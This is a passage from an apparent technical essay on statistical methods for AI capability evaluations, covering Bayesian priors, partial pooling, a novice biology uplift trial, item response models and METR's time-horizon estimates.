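*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses the same beta distribution, described by its mean and the correlation 1/(1+φ), with a uniform prior from 0 to 1 on each. This is easier to interpret than a prior on φ, and it gives plenty of weight to polarised tasks. When the mean is 30%, the distribution has peaks at both ends if φ is below about 1.4. The probability of this is 59% under the uniform prior on the correlation, but only 13% under the prior that Luettgau and colleagues used, an exponential distribution for φ with a mean of 10. Their data set was large enough that the choice of prior didn't matter much, but it might matter with only a few dozen runs.

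All-or-nothing results also cause problems for methods without priors. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) compared several ways of giving feedback when AI models edit large files of R code. In 81.9% of the combinations of task and feedback method, an AI model's runs were all correct or all incorrect. Ordinary logistic regression has no best estimate for such a task, because a logit further from zero always fits the results slightly better. The researchers therefore used a linear model for the probability, but its assumptions about errors failed too, and they described the resulting p-values as nominal checks. A Bayesian prior keeps the estimates finite, but for a task with ten straight failures, the prior largely determines how close to zero the estimated probability of success gets.

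### The prior on the spread between domains

In the coding and reasoning example, τ has a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 logits, which implies a 95% chance, before any data, that τ is below 0.2. Near a success rate of 50%, 0.1 logits is 2.5 percentage points. But the two domains came out at −0.1 and 1.7, about 1.8 logits apart. If their true logits differed by that much, the most probable τ would be about 0.35, and the prior probability of a τ that large is about 1 in 2,000.

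This conflict did little harm because each domain had thousands of questions. Even with τ fixed at 0.1, the own-data weight w would be about 0.76 for coding and 0.90 for reasoning. τ wasn't fixed, so the data could also raise it.

With 12 tasks per domain and a success rate of 45%, the sampling variance on the logit scale is 1/(12 × 0.45 × 0.55), or 0.34. With τ fixed at 0.1, the weight on a domain's own data would be 0.01/(0.01 + 0.34), or about 0.03. The other 97% of the weight would go to the overall average, so the domains would in effect be merged.

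Updating τ from the data barely helps with a dataset this small. The table shows results under four priors on τ for the five hacking domains from the previous section, where the AI model solved 10 of 12 web-attack tasks and 27 of 60 tasks overall. The calculation uses the binomial likelihood, holds the mean at 45%, and averages over τ numerically.

| Prior on τ, in logits | Estimate for web attacks | Chance that the true rate exceeds 60% |
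|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 46% | under 1% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 60% | about 50% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 66% | about 65% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 65% | about 65% |

With the narrowest prior, an AI model that solved 83% of the web-attack tasks would seem almost certain to be below a 60% threshold. An evaluator working from a published example could reach that conclusion without noticing that it depended on a single number. This is a real risk because UK AISI's own summary, *HiBayES*, recommends the framework especially for small data sets.

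Other published defaults are much wider. An example for RBesT, a package for combining clinical trials, uses a half-normal prior with a scale of 1 for yes-or-no outcomes, ten times the scale in the coding and reasoning example. The current documentation for HiBayES uses an exponential prior with a mean of 1 in its simple example, and offers exponential priors for deeper hierarchies as an alternative "when HalfNormal priors are too informative". For a small evaluation, a scale of about 1 seems a better starting point than 0.1. If results from earlier AI models on the same domains exist, basing the prior on them would be better still. The evaluator should repeat the analysis with at least one narrower and one wider prior and report how much the estimate changes.

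The prior on the average can cause a similar problem when successes are rare. A Normal(0, 1) prior on a logit puts 95% of its probability between success rates of 12% and 88%. That range may suit a general benchmark, but AI models almost never solve many dangerous tasks. If an AI model fails all 20 tasks, its estimated success rate is about 11% under this prior, compared with 4.5% under the flat prior. The software lets evaluators set the prior's centre and width, so those who expect low success rates can lower the centre.

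### Simulating from the priors

A prior predictive check reveals unrealistic priors before any testing. The evaluator draws values from the priors, simulates success rates and results from them, and checks whether they look plausible. With an average near 50% and τ at 0.1, the true success rates in the best and worst of five domains would typically differ by about 6 percentage points. Someone who has seen AI models do well at web attacks and badly at cryptography would reject such a small gap as implausible. With τ at 1, the typical difference would be about 50 points.

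Checking the simulated success rates as well as the simulated scores is important because the scores would look reasonably varied even under a prior that allows almost no real differences between domains. With 12 tasks per domain, the best and worst of five domains would differ by about four solved tasks on average even if their true rates were identical.

### Fitting and checking

For most hierarchical models, no formula gives the posterior exactly, so software draws samples from it using Markov chain Monte Carlo. A chain moves through combinations of values for all the unknown quantities, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The fraction of draws in which a domain's success rate exceeds 40% estimates the probability that it does.

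Luettgau and colleagues run four chains, each with 2,000 warm-up steps that they discard and 2,000 to 4,000 that they keep. They then check several measures:

- R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It should be close to 1, because chains that started in different places should end up exploring the same region.
- Divergences are steps where the sampler's numerical approximation broke down, often in a narrow region of the kind that a small τ creates. There should ideally be none. The example settings in HiBayES's *Getting Started* flag a fit that has more than five.
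- The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give the same precision. Successive steps in a chain resemble each other, so it can be much smaller than the number of draws.

These measures show only whether the computer has found the posterior. The 46% estimate for web attacks could pass them all, because it is the correct answer under a bad prior.

A posterior predictive check has a better chance of detecting the problem. The evaluator simulates new data sets from the fitted statistical model and compares them with the real one. In the hacking example, the best and worst domains differ by eight solved tasks. With the half-normal prior at a scale of 0.1, a gap that large would appear in only about 2% of simulated data sets. For repeated runs, the evaluator can compare the share of tasks whose runs all succeed or all fail. In the earlier example with a 30% average,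 a fitted plain binomial would predict a share of about 3%, while the beta-binomial gives 67%. Luettgau and colleagues include posterior predictive checks in their workflow but do not demonstrate them.

### Comparing rival statistical models on GAIA

Checks like these can rule out a statistical model, but they don't show which of two that look acceptable is better. To compare them, Luettgau and colleagues use the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well a fitted statistical model would predict new data. WAIC measures how well the statistical model predicts the existing observations, then subtracts a penalty for flexibility. On their scale, values closer to zero are better.

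They applied it to GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants with 165 tasks at three difficulty levels. They tested four AI models from late 2024 and early 2025: o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview. They planned ten runs per task. They ran o1 and o3-mini at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. The runs produced 11,650 results, although GPT-4.5-preview contributed only 789, or about five per task. Most tasks had success rates near 0 or 1.

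The researchers compared three statistical models. Two predicted success from the AI model, the task, its difficulty and the reasoning effort, and they differed only in using a beta-binomial or a binomial likelihood. The third was a binomial model without reasoning effort. The beta-binomial model had a better WAIC than both others, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for agent evaluations in general.

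The binomial version is described as lacking a separate success probability for each task. Its formula does contain a task effect, but all the AI models share it. The beta-binomial version also allows one AI model to always pass a task that the others usually fail, and AI models with different strengths will produce many such results.

The comparison is weaker evidence about reasoning effort, because the winning statistical model both used a different likelihood from the third one and added an effort term. Comparing two beta-binomial models, one with reasoning effort and one without, would have isolated the effect of effort. The fitted coefficients are more direct evidence. More effort improved o3-mini's results at every difficulty level, but improved o1's only on easy and medium tasks.

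An evaluator using WAIC or cross-validation also has to decide what counts as new data. Predicting the result of another run on a task the AI model has already tried is much easier than predicting its result on a task it hasn't tried. If the evaluation is about the wider population of tasks, it is better to leave out all the runs of a task, or of a whole task family, and check how well the statistical model predicts them when fitted to the remaining data.

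### How the hierarchical method compares with others

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, compares four ways of calculating uncertainty: ordinary confidence intervals, resampling individual items, resampling whole clusters of items, and hierarchical Bayesian models. The researchers used question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark, and also tested the methods on the agent benchmark with scarce data.

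The two methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates, which could lead an evaluator to report false differences between AI models. Resampling whole clusters accounted for the grouping, but its estimates varied substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates on the agent benchmark. Their estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from cluster resampling.

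This is good evidence that the method copes with missing data, but estimates can be stable without being accurate. A strong prior also makes estimates stable, because new data hardly change them. For example, the 46% estimate for web attacks would barely change if the evaluator dropped half the tasks. To show that the low-data estimates are more accurate, researchers would need to compare them with success rates from a much larger set of tasks, as Fogliato and colleagues did for accuracy by topic.

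### When nobody has labelled the groups

All these methods require knowing which tasks belong together. Sometimes nobody has recorded the groups, as with collections of attack prompts whose writers produced many variations on a few ideas. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) infers the groups from the prompts' wording. It uses a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for prompts with similar meanings, then merges the most similar prompts step by step until a given number of clusters remains. It treats that number as unknown and estimates it partly from the test results.

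All prompts in a cluster share one success rate, which has a flat prior. The overall score is the average of the clusters' success rates, so twenty versions of one attack count no more than a single version of another. In the previous section's terms, this is complete pooling within clusters and no pooling between them.

The researchers tested the method on four sets of attack prompts, using two small language models that answered each prompt 25 times. Its average error in predicting results for prompts left out of the fitting was 4% to 73% lower than that of methods that ignored the clusters. Treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

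The correction can change which AI model looks more vulnerable, depending on who or what does the grouping. On one attack set, the raw success rates were 31% against the first model and 21% against the second. After the correction, they were 26% and 24%. When the researchers instead used groups labelled by people, the corrected rates were 20% and 23%, which reversed the order.

The corrected intervals are often narrower than the ordinary ones, even though the method reduces the number of independent samples. For the first AI model on that attack set, the interval narrowed from 22–40% to 24–28%. This happens because the corrected interval applies only to this fixed set of attack ideas, which 25 runs per prompt measure well. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new attacks needs to add a distribution for the clusters' success rates, with its own τ.

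### A trial of AI help to novices in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) applied partial pooling to a dangerous capability that is especially expensive to measure. The study tested whether AI models help people with almost no laboratory experience do practical work of the kind involved in making a virus. The tasks used harmless materials.

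The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. The researchers randomly assigned 153 participants to two arms. The 76 people in the control arm could use the internet but not AI models. The 77 in the other arm could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which arm each participant was in.

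The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the three central tasks out of five. Four people with AI access did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result was therefore compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

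The results for the separate tasks were as follows. The counts follow from the published differences and ratios.

| Task | Internet only (of 76) | With AI (of 77) | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 59 | 63 | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture (central) | 42 | 53 | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning (central) | 14 | 12 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production (central) | 9 | 14 | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
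| RNA quantification | 5 | 8 | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

No single task showed a statistically significant difference in the full group, though four of the five ratios were above 1. The trial had too little data mainly because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the control arm's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

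After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues fitted four Bayesian models to all five tasks. Two used only the totals for each task, and two used each participant's results and included a term for individual skill. In each pair, one model estimated the effect of AI separately for each task, and the other partially pooled it across tasks. The researchers chose among the four using leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a model predicts an observation it was not fitted to. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

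| Statistical model | Cross-validation score |
|---|---|
| Participants, partially pooled | −309.0 |
| Participants, separate tasks | −310.8 |
| Task totals, partially pooled | −362.7 |
| Task totals, separate tasks | −364.9 |

They selected the first model. Nearly all of its advantage came from the term for individual skill, which raised the score by about 54 points. This makes sense because the same people attempted all five tasks, and someone who was good at one was probably good at others. Partial pooling across tasks raised the score by only about 2 points, so the data gave little reason to prefer it. The case for pooling the effect of AI therefore rests mostly on the prior judgement that the five effects should be similar.

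For the three central tasks together, the pooled risk ratio was 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, this interval is about half as wide as the unpooled one. Narrowing it that much without pooling would have required roughly four times as many participants.

Pooling also moved the estimate from below 1 to above it. The main outcome depended on nine people in total, so the better results for cell culture, virus production and the two tasks outside the central sequence easily outweighed its result. This is reasonable if AI helps with different laboratory tasks to a similar extent, but the participants' conversations with the AI models give some reason to doubt that it does. The AI models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often got sequences and materials wrong for molecular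 cloning, the one task where the AI arm did slightly worse. The researchers could not have learned this from the success counts alone, and it is evidence against treating the five tasks as exchangeable.

The tasks also weren't fully independent. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so an AI model that helped with the first would raise success on the second even if it gave no further help. The term for individual skill may account for some of this dependence, but it doesn't represent the requirement to complete cell culture first.

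Hong and colleagues also used the statistical model to predict the effect of AI on a new task of the same general kind. They estimated a risk ratio of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and concluded that the data probably rule out a ratio above 2.62 for a typical task. That upper limit depends on how much the effect of AI varies between tasks. Five tasks are too few to estimate this variation well, so the prior on it matters as much as in the hacking example. The risk ratio also depends on how hard the task is. If AI multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, the risk ratio is 1.46 for a task that 5% of people complete unaided, but only 1.07 for one that 80% complete. A new task much harder than these five could therefore have a larger ratio.

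To get more information from each participant, a separate analysis counted how many steps of a task they completed. Participants with AI access did better at 21 of the 22 recorded steps, and for each of the four tasks analysed, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. This supports the pooled estimate, which points to a modest benefit, although many of the steps come early in a task and people who got further did not necessarily finish.

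The estimate applies to novices with four hours of training in using AI, and to AI models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues advise against using it as a worst-case estimate.

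## Pooling across AI models: item response and time horizons

The best-fitting statistical model of the biology trial included a term for each participant's skill, because the same people attempted all five tasks. Evaluators can include a similar term for each AI model, since a new AI model usually attempts many of the tasks that earlier ones did. The earlier results show how hard each of those tasks is, which makes the new AI model's results more informative. Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate the AI models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together.

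### Ability and difficulty

The simplest version is the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model:

logit(p) = a − b.

Here p is the chance that a given AI model solves a given task, a is the AI model's ability, and b is the task's difficulty. When a equals b, p is 50%. Only the difference between a and b affects p, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, c, for each task:

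logit(p) = c(a − b).

Discrimination, c, measures how sharply a task separates strong from weak AI models. If an AI model's ability is 1 above a task's difficulty, it solves the task 88% of the time when c is 2, but only 62% when c is 0.5. Estimating a separate c for every task requires results from many AI models of different abilities, so the one-parameter model is often safer when there are only a few AI models.

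Suppose a hacking evaluation has 12 easy tasks and 12 hard ones, with equal difficulty within each set. An older AI model tries every task once and solves 9 of the easy tasks and 3 of the hard ones. Its logits are 1.1 and −1.1, so the hard tasks are about 2.2 logits harder. A new AI model tries only the hard tasks and solves 6, which is a logit of 0. Its predicted logit on the easy tasks is therefore 2.2, or a success rate of 90%.

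On the logit scale, the previous section's formula gives a sampling variance of 0.44 for each of the older AI model's two results and 0.33 for the new AI model's result. If several older AI models had tried all 24 tasks and done equally well, their part of the variance would be divided by the number of those models.

| Older AI models | Variance of the predicted logit | 95% interval for the new AI model on easy tasks |
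|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 51% to 99% |
| 6 | 0.48 | 70% to 97% |
| Unlimited | 0.33 | 74% to 97% |

Data from earlier AI models can remove the uncertainty about how hard the tasks are, but not the 0.33 that comes from having only 12 runs of the new model. The calculation assumes that the gap between the easy and hard tasks is the same for every AI model.

Item response models also help an evaluator choose which tasks to run. Tasks that an AI model almost always solves give little information about its ability. Under the one-parameter model, each run adds p(1−p) to the precision of the ability estimate, where p is the probability that the AI model solves the task. This is 0.25 for a task it solves half the time and about 0.05 for one it solves 95% of the time, so one run of the first task gives about as much information as five runs of the second.

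### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Most readers would find an ability of 2.2 logits hard to interpret. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, instead expresses ability in human working time. An AI model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of solving. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish such a task in much less than two hours.

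*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) expanded METR's task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The tasks fall into 79 families and take people between about a second and 30 hours. They mainly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

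METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those.

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, sets out its curve in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026). For a task that takes people time t, it is

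logit(p) = β(log h − log t).

Each AI model has its own h, which is its 50% horizon, and its own slope β, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon,

h × (1/4)^(1/β).

With a 50% horizon of four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour if β is 1 and 15 minutes if β is 0.5.

If β were the same for every AI model, this would be the one-parameter model with ability β log h and difficulty β log t, except that human time fixes each task's difficulty in advance. So in METR's version, two tasks of the same length count as equally hard, even if every AI model solves one and fails the other.

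METR's headline method fits each AI model's curve separately instead of pooling across models. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so that large families don't dominate. To get confidence intervals, it resamples families, then tasks within them, then runs, and refits the curve each time.

### What the slopes should shrink towards

Until March 2026, METR's software shrank the slopes towards zero by subtracting a penalty proportional to β² from the measure of fit. This has the same effect as a bell-curve prior centred on zero. A slope of zero would mean that an AI model does equally well on one-minute and ten-hour tasks, which nobody expects. Barry reports that removing the penalty lowered recent AI models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

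A prior on the slope changes the estimated time horizon. Suppose the data firmly establish that a strong AI model solves 80% of one-hour tasks and a weak one solves 20%. Each model's curve has to pass through its success rate at one hour, so the slope determines the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the model's horizon.

| Slope β | 50% horizon, strong AI model | 50% horizon, weak AI model |
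|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.0 hours | 15 minutes |
| 0.8 | 5.7 hours | 11 minutes |
| 0.6 | 10.1 hours | 6 minutes |

Shrinking the slopes towards zero therefore makes strong AI models look stronger and weak ones look weaker. Barry found the same pattern in METR's results, along with generally lower 80% horizons. More data would have reduced the error, but the strongest AI models have the fewest informative tasks, so the prior affected their estimates the most.

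The average slope of the other AI models is a more reasonable target for shrinkage, because it is what an evaluator would expect for a new AI model before testing it. When Barry tried shrinking slopes towards this average, predictions kept improving as the shrinkage got stronger. At full shrinkage, all the AI models share one slope but keep separate horizons, which is called complete pooling of the slopes.

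To compare the shared slope with other methods, Barry took each AI model and task family in turn, left out that AI model's runs on that family, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the missing results. The shared slope predicted best on both squared error and likelihood. The alternatives included curves with thicker tails, a survival curve and several methods that assumed no particular shape. The real differences in slope were so small compared with the noise that the best own-data weight in the shrinkage formula was close to zero.

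The separate slopes are noisy partly because the logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the curve predicted a 99.9% chance of success, compared with 0.7 if it predicted 50%. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore flatten the curve. Barry tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic AI model from February 2026, by changing all its results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

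Sharing the slope makes a large difference to this AI model's estimated horizons. With the shared slope, Barry's figures imply a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes, the latter up from 1 hour 10 minutes. The prediction test supports the shared slope in general but is weaker evidence about the top of the range, because most of the predicted results were on tasks much shorter than eight hours.

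### Estimating difficulty from the results

Human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an AI model. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models with a statistical model that also learns difficulty from the runs. In this section's notation, its main equations are

logit(p) = a − βb

b = f(log t) + family effect + task effect.

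The function f converts human time into expected difficulty using a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, that can only rise. The family effect allows all the tasks in a family to be harder or easier than their length suggests, and the task effect does the same for a single task. Both effects come from bell curves centred on zero, with spreads that can change with task length. Each task's estimated difficulty is partially pooled towards the value f predicts from its human time, so it combines that prediction with the results of every AI model that tried the task.

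Finally, the statistical model uses the beta-binomial likelihood from the previous section, so that repeated runs of one task by one AI model are correlated. Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs had the same outcome in 83% of the pairs of AI model and task. They would have expected about 60% if runs were independent and success rates followed a shared-slope curve. Some of this gap arises because that curve gives all tasks of the same length the same success rate, so the gap would shrink if the comparison allowed for differences in difficulty between those tasks.

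METR gives a similar example for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean an AI model will probably solve any given two-hour task if it gets a few attempts.

To test their statistical model, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families into five groups and predicted each group's results from fits to the other four. They used four measures of accuracy, two of which score the 50% and 80% horizons directly, and weighted the tasks in three ways, which gave 12 scores. METR's separate slopes did worse than a shared slope on 11 of the 12, which supports Barry's finding. The full model did better than the shared slope on all 12, and so did a simpler model whose only change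 was to replace the straight line with f.

The two tests measure different things because Barry left out one AI model's runs on a task family, while Nguyen and Fithian left out every AI model's. In their test, no AI model had tried the held-out tasks, so the learned difficulties of individual tasks could not help with the predictions. The improvement had to come from better estimates of f and of the AI models' abilities. The learned difficulties could also help when a new AI model attempts tasks that other AI models have already tried, but neither test measures by how much.

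The success of the shared spline shows how pooling across AI models can help. Barry had also tried fitting a separate spline to each AI model, but this did not beat the shared slope. A few hundred noisy results are too few to determine a flexible curve for one AI model, but pooling 26 AI models provides enough data.

The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flatness also makes horizons in this range unstable. For example, if an AI model solves 55% of two-minute tasks and 45% of 30-minute ones, raising its success rate by five percentage points at every task length moves its 50% horizon to 30 minutes, while lowering it by five points moves the horizon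 to 2 minutes.

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals, which account for the choice of tasks but not for the error from a wrongly shaped curve. For the strongest AI models, the three fitted curves nearly coincide, so the new method gives little reason to revise their 50% horizons.

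Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with their own estimates of ability, a. After rescaling, the two were almost identical, with abilities explaining 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. METR's horizons may therefore measure relative ability better than they measure the length of task an AI model can do. To check whether a new AI model is more capable than the last, an evaluator can use the ability estimates directly. Converting them into hours adds error from f, and this error is largest where f is flat.

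### What an 80% horizon means

An attacker who can't easily retry would need an AI model that succeeds much more than half the time, so higher success rates may matter more for some threats. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, February 2026) argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Moss fitted METR's data with a Bayesian two-parameter model in which a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, plus a random term for each task.

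Moss distinguished two definitions of an 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which the AI model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the task length at which the model's average success rate across all tasks of that length is 80%.

Suppose that, at some length, a third of the tasks are typical, a third are 1.8 logits easier and a third are 1.8 logits harder. If the AI model solves typical tasks 80% of the time, it solves the easier ones 96% of the time and the harder ones 40% of the time, so the average is only 72%. The harder tasks lower the average more than the easier ones raise it, because success rates can't exceed 100%. The AI model would average 80% only on shorter tasks. If it solves typical tasks 50% of the time, the three rates are 50%, 86% and 14%, which average 50%, so both definitions give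 the same 50% horizon.

These were the 80% horizons for two AI models from Anthropic. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from a reply by Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper on time horizons. Kwa wasn't certain that Opus 4.5 was the AI model in Moss's chart.

| Method | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| METR | about 15 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Moss, typical task | 21 minutes | about 110 minutes |
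| Moss, average over tasks | 0.8 minutes | about 5 minutes |

Moss had assumed that METR's figures referred to typical tasks. Kwa replied that they were closer to the average, because METR fits its curve to all runs on all tasks of each length. When tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, success falls more gradually with length, so the fitted slope is lower. Barry agreed that METR's curve already includes this variation. Moss withdrew the claim about typical tasks but maintained that METR's figure doesn't clearly match either definition.

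Barry had also built a Bayesian version and agreed with Moss that the average over tasks was the right quantity. But Barry's 80% horizons for recent leading AI models were about twice METR's, while Moss's were several times shorter. Barry suggested that they disagreed because they treated tasks that nobody had been timed on differently. Moss took all the human times as exact, including experts' estimates, so any error in an estimate counted as a real difference in difficulty. Barry separated tasks with measured times from those with estimated times, and calculated horizons only for the measured ones. Moss thought this could explain the gap.

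Differences in discrimination between tasks probably also contribute to Moss's gap. Moss estimated that one standard deviation of unexplained difficulty was equivalent to making a task 4.7 times longer. If all tasks had the same discrimination, that spread could make the average-based horizon at most 3.7 times shorter than the typical one (4.7 to the power 0.84, because 80% of a bell curve lies below 0.84 standard deviations). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was about 26 times shorter. Success on a task with low discrimination rises slowly with ability, so a few such tasks can hold the average below 80% even at short lengths.

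The average over tasks is the better definition for an evaluator concerned about a whole class of tasks, but it should include only real differences in difficulty. Moss's very short horizons are therefore likely too low. Barry's higher horizons depend on the timed tasks being representative of the rest, which is doubtful for long tasks because few of them have timings.

METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (Kwa, 2026) explains that METR's simpler curve, with only two parameters, can't fit high and low success rates separately. An AI model that improves on tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because its fitted slope becomes shallower. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, close to the 299 straight failures needed to put an upper bound of 1% on a success rate.

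### Estimates at the edge of the task set

For an AI model with a 20-minute horizon, there are hundreds of results on both sides of the point where its curve crosses 50%. For an AI model with a 12-hour horizon, few tasks are longer than the horizon and none are longer than 30 hours. With so little data on long tasks, the estimate depends on the curve's slope, which depends mostly on results from much shorter tasks.

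The published time-horizon intervals are wide. For Opus 4.5, Kwa gives an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and the upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task. Kwa notes that comparisons between AI models are somewhat more precise because the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy selection raises all their scores together.

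A few tasks can also have a large effect on an AI model's estimated horizon. When Barry left out the roughly 15% of METR's tasks that are public, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had an average success rate of 25%, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 97%.

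Training on the public tasks could have caused such a jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Barry points out that the model does well on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere. The most likely explanation is that it is unusually good at one kind of task, which makes up a large share of the long tasks that matter most for its horizon. Both estimates are within the published interval, so the interval represents the uncertainty fairly, but a ranking based only on the 12-hour figure would leave that uncertainty out.

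Errors in the human times add further uncertainty. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates are within a factor of 4. In a discussion of Moss's analysis, Barry said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured times.

We probably overestimate the lengths of the tasks that look longest, for the same reason that the best hitters in April usually do less well over the rest of the season. Suppose the true lengths of similar tasks are centred on 4 hours, with a standard deviation of 1 in their natural logarithms, and an expert estimates one task at 24 hours. Barry puts the standard deviation of such estimates at 1.05 on the same scale. The shrinkage formula then gives an own-data weight of 1/(1 + 1.05²), or 0.48, and a best estimate of about 9.4 hours for the task's length.

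To estimate the effect on horizons, Barry added more noise to the human times, measured how the results changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% horizon by 36% with METR's curve, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but by only 6% with the shared slope, to 7 hours 51 minutes. The two methods had differed by more than three hours before the correction, so their agreement afterwards is another reason to prefer the shared slope. The extrapolation is very uncertain, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain had no effect in some simulations and more than doubled the horizon in others.

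Another correction, counting failed human attempts, would raise the horizons. METR uses only successful attempts, so it leaves out people who worked on a task for hours and gave up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts makes horizons 28 to 47% longer. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the AI models similarly moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope.

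Other task sets have had the same limit. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) measured how well an OpenAI model performs when it must answer without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the tasks, so the researchers could say only that its 50% horizon was between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. This still showed much faster progress than they had forecast, since their median prediction was that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

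When the tasks give so little information, an evaluator might also use the trend in earlier AI models' abilities. Moss did this by giving each AI model's ability a prior centred on a curve through the release dates. Four shapes of curve fitted the existing data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The average forecast for reaching a 50% horizon of one month was September 2028 with steady exponential growth and November 2027 with accelerating growth. The trend could provide a useful prior for an AI model near the edge of the data, but further out the forecast depends mostly on the assumed shape.

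In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite." Half of the uncorrected interval for Opus 4.6, on a logarithmic scale, was already above 16 hours. An evaluator can still conclude that an AI model is near or past the limit of what the task set can measure, but differences between AI models' time horizons above 16 hours mean very little.

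Adding harder tasks is a more direct remedy than fitting a better curve. METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but AI models did worse on tasks that required judgement. For instance, when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

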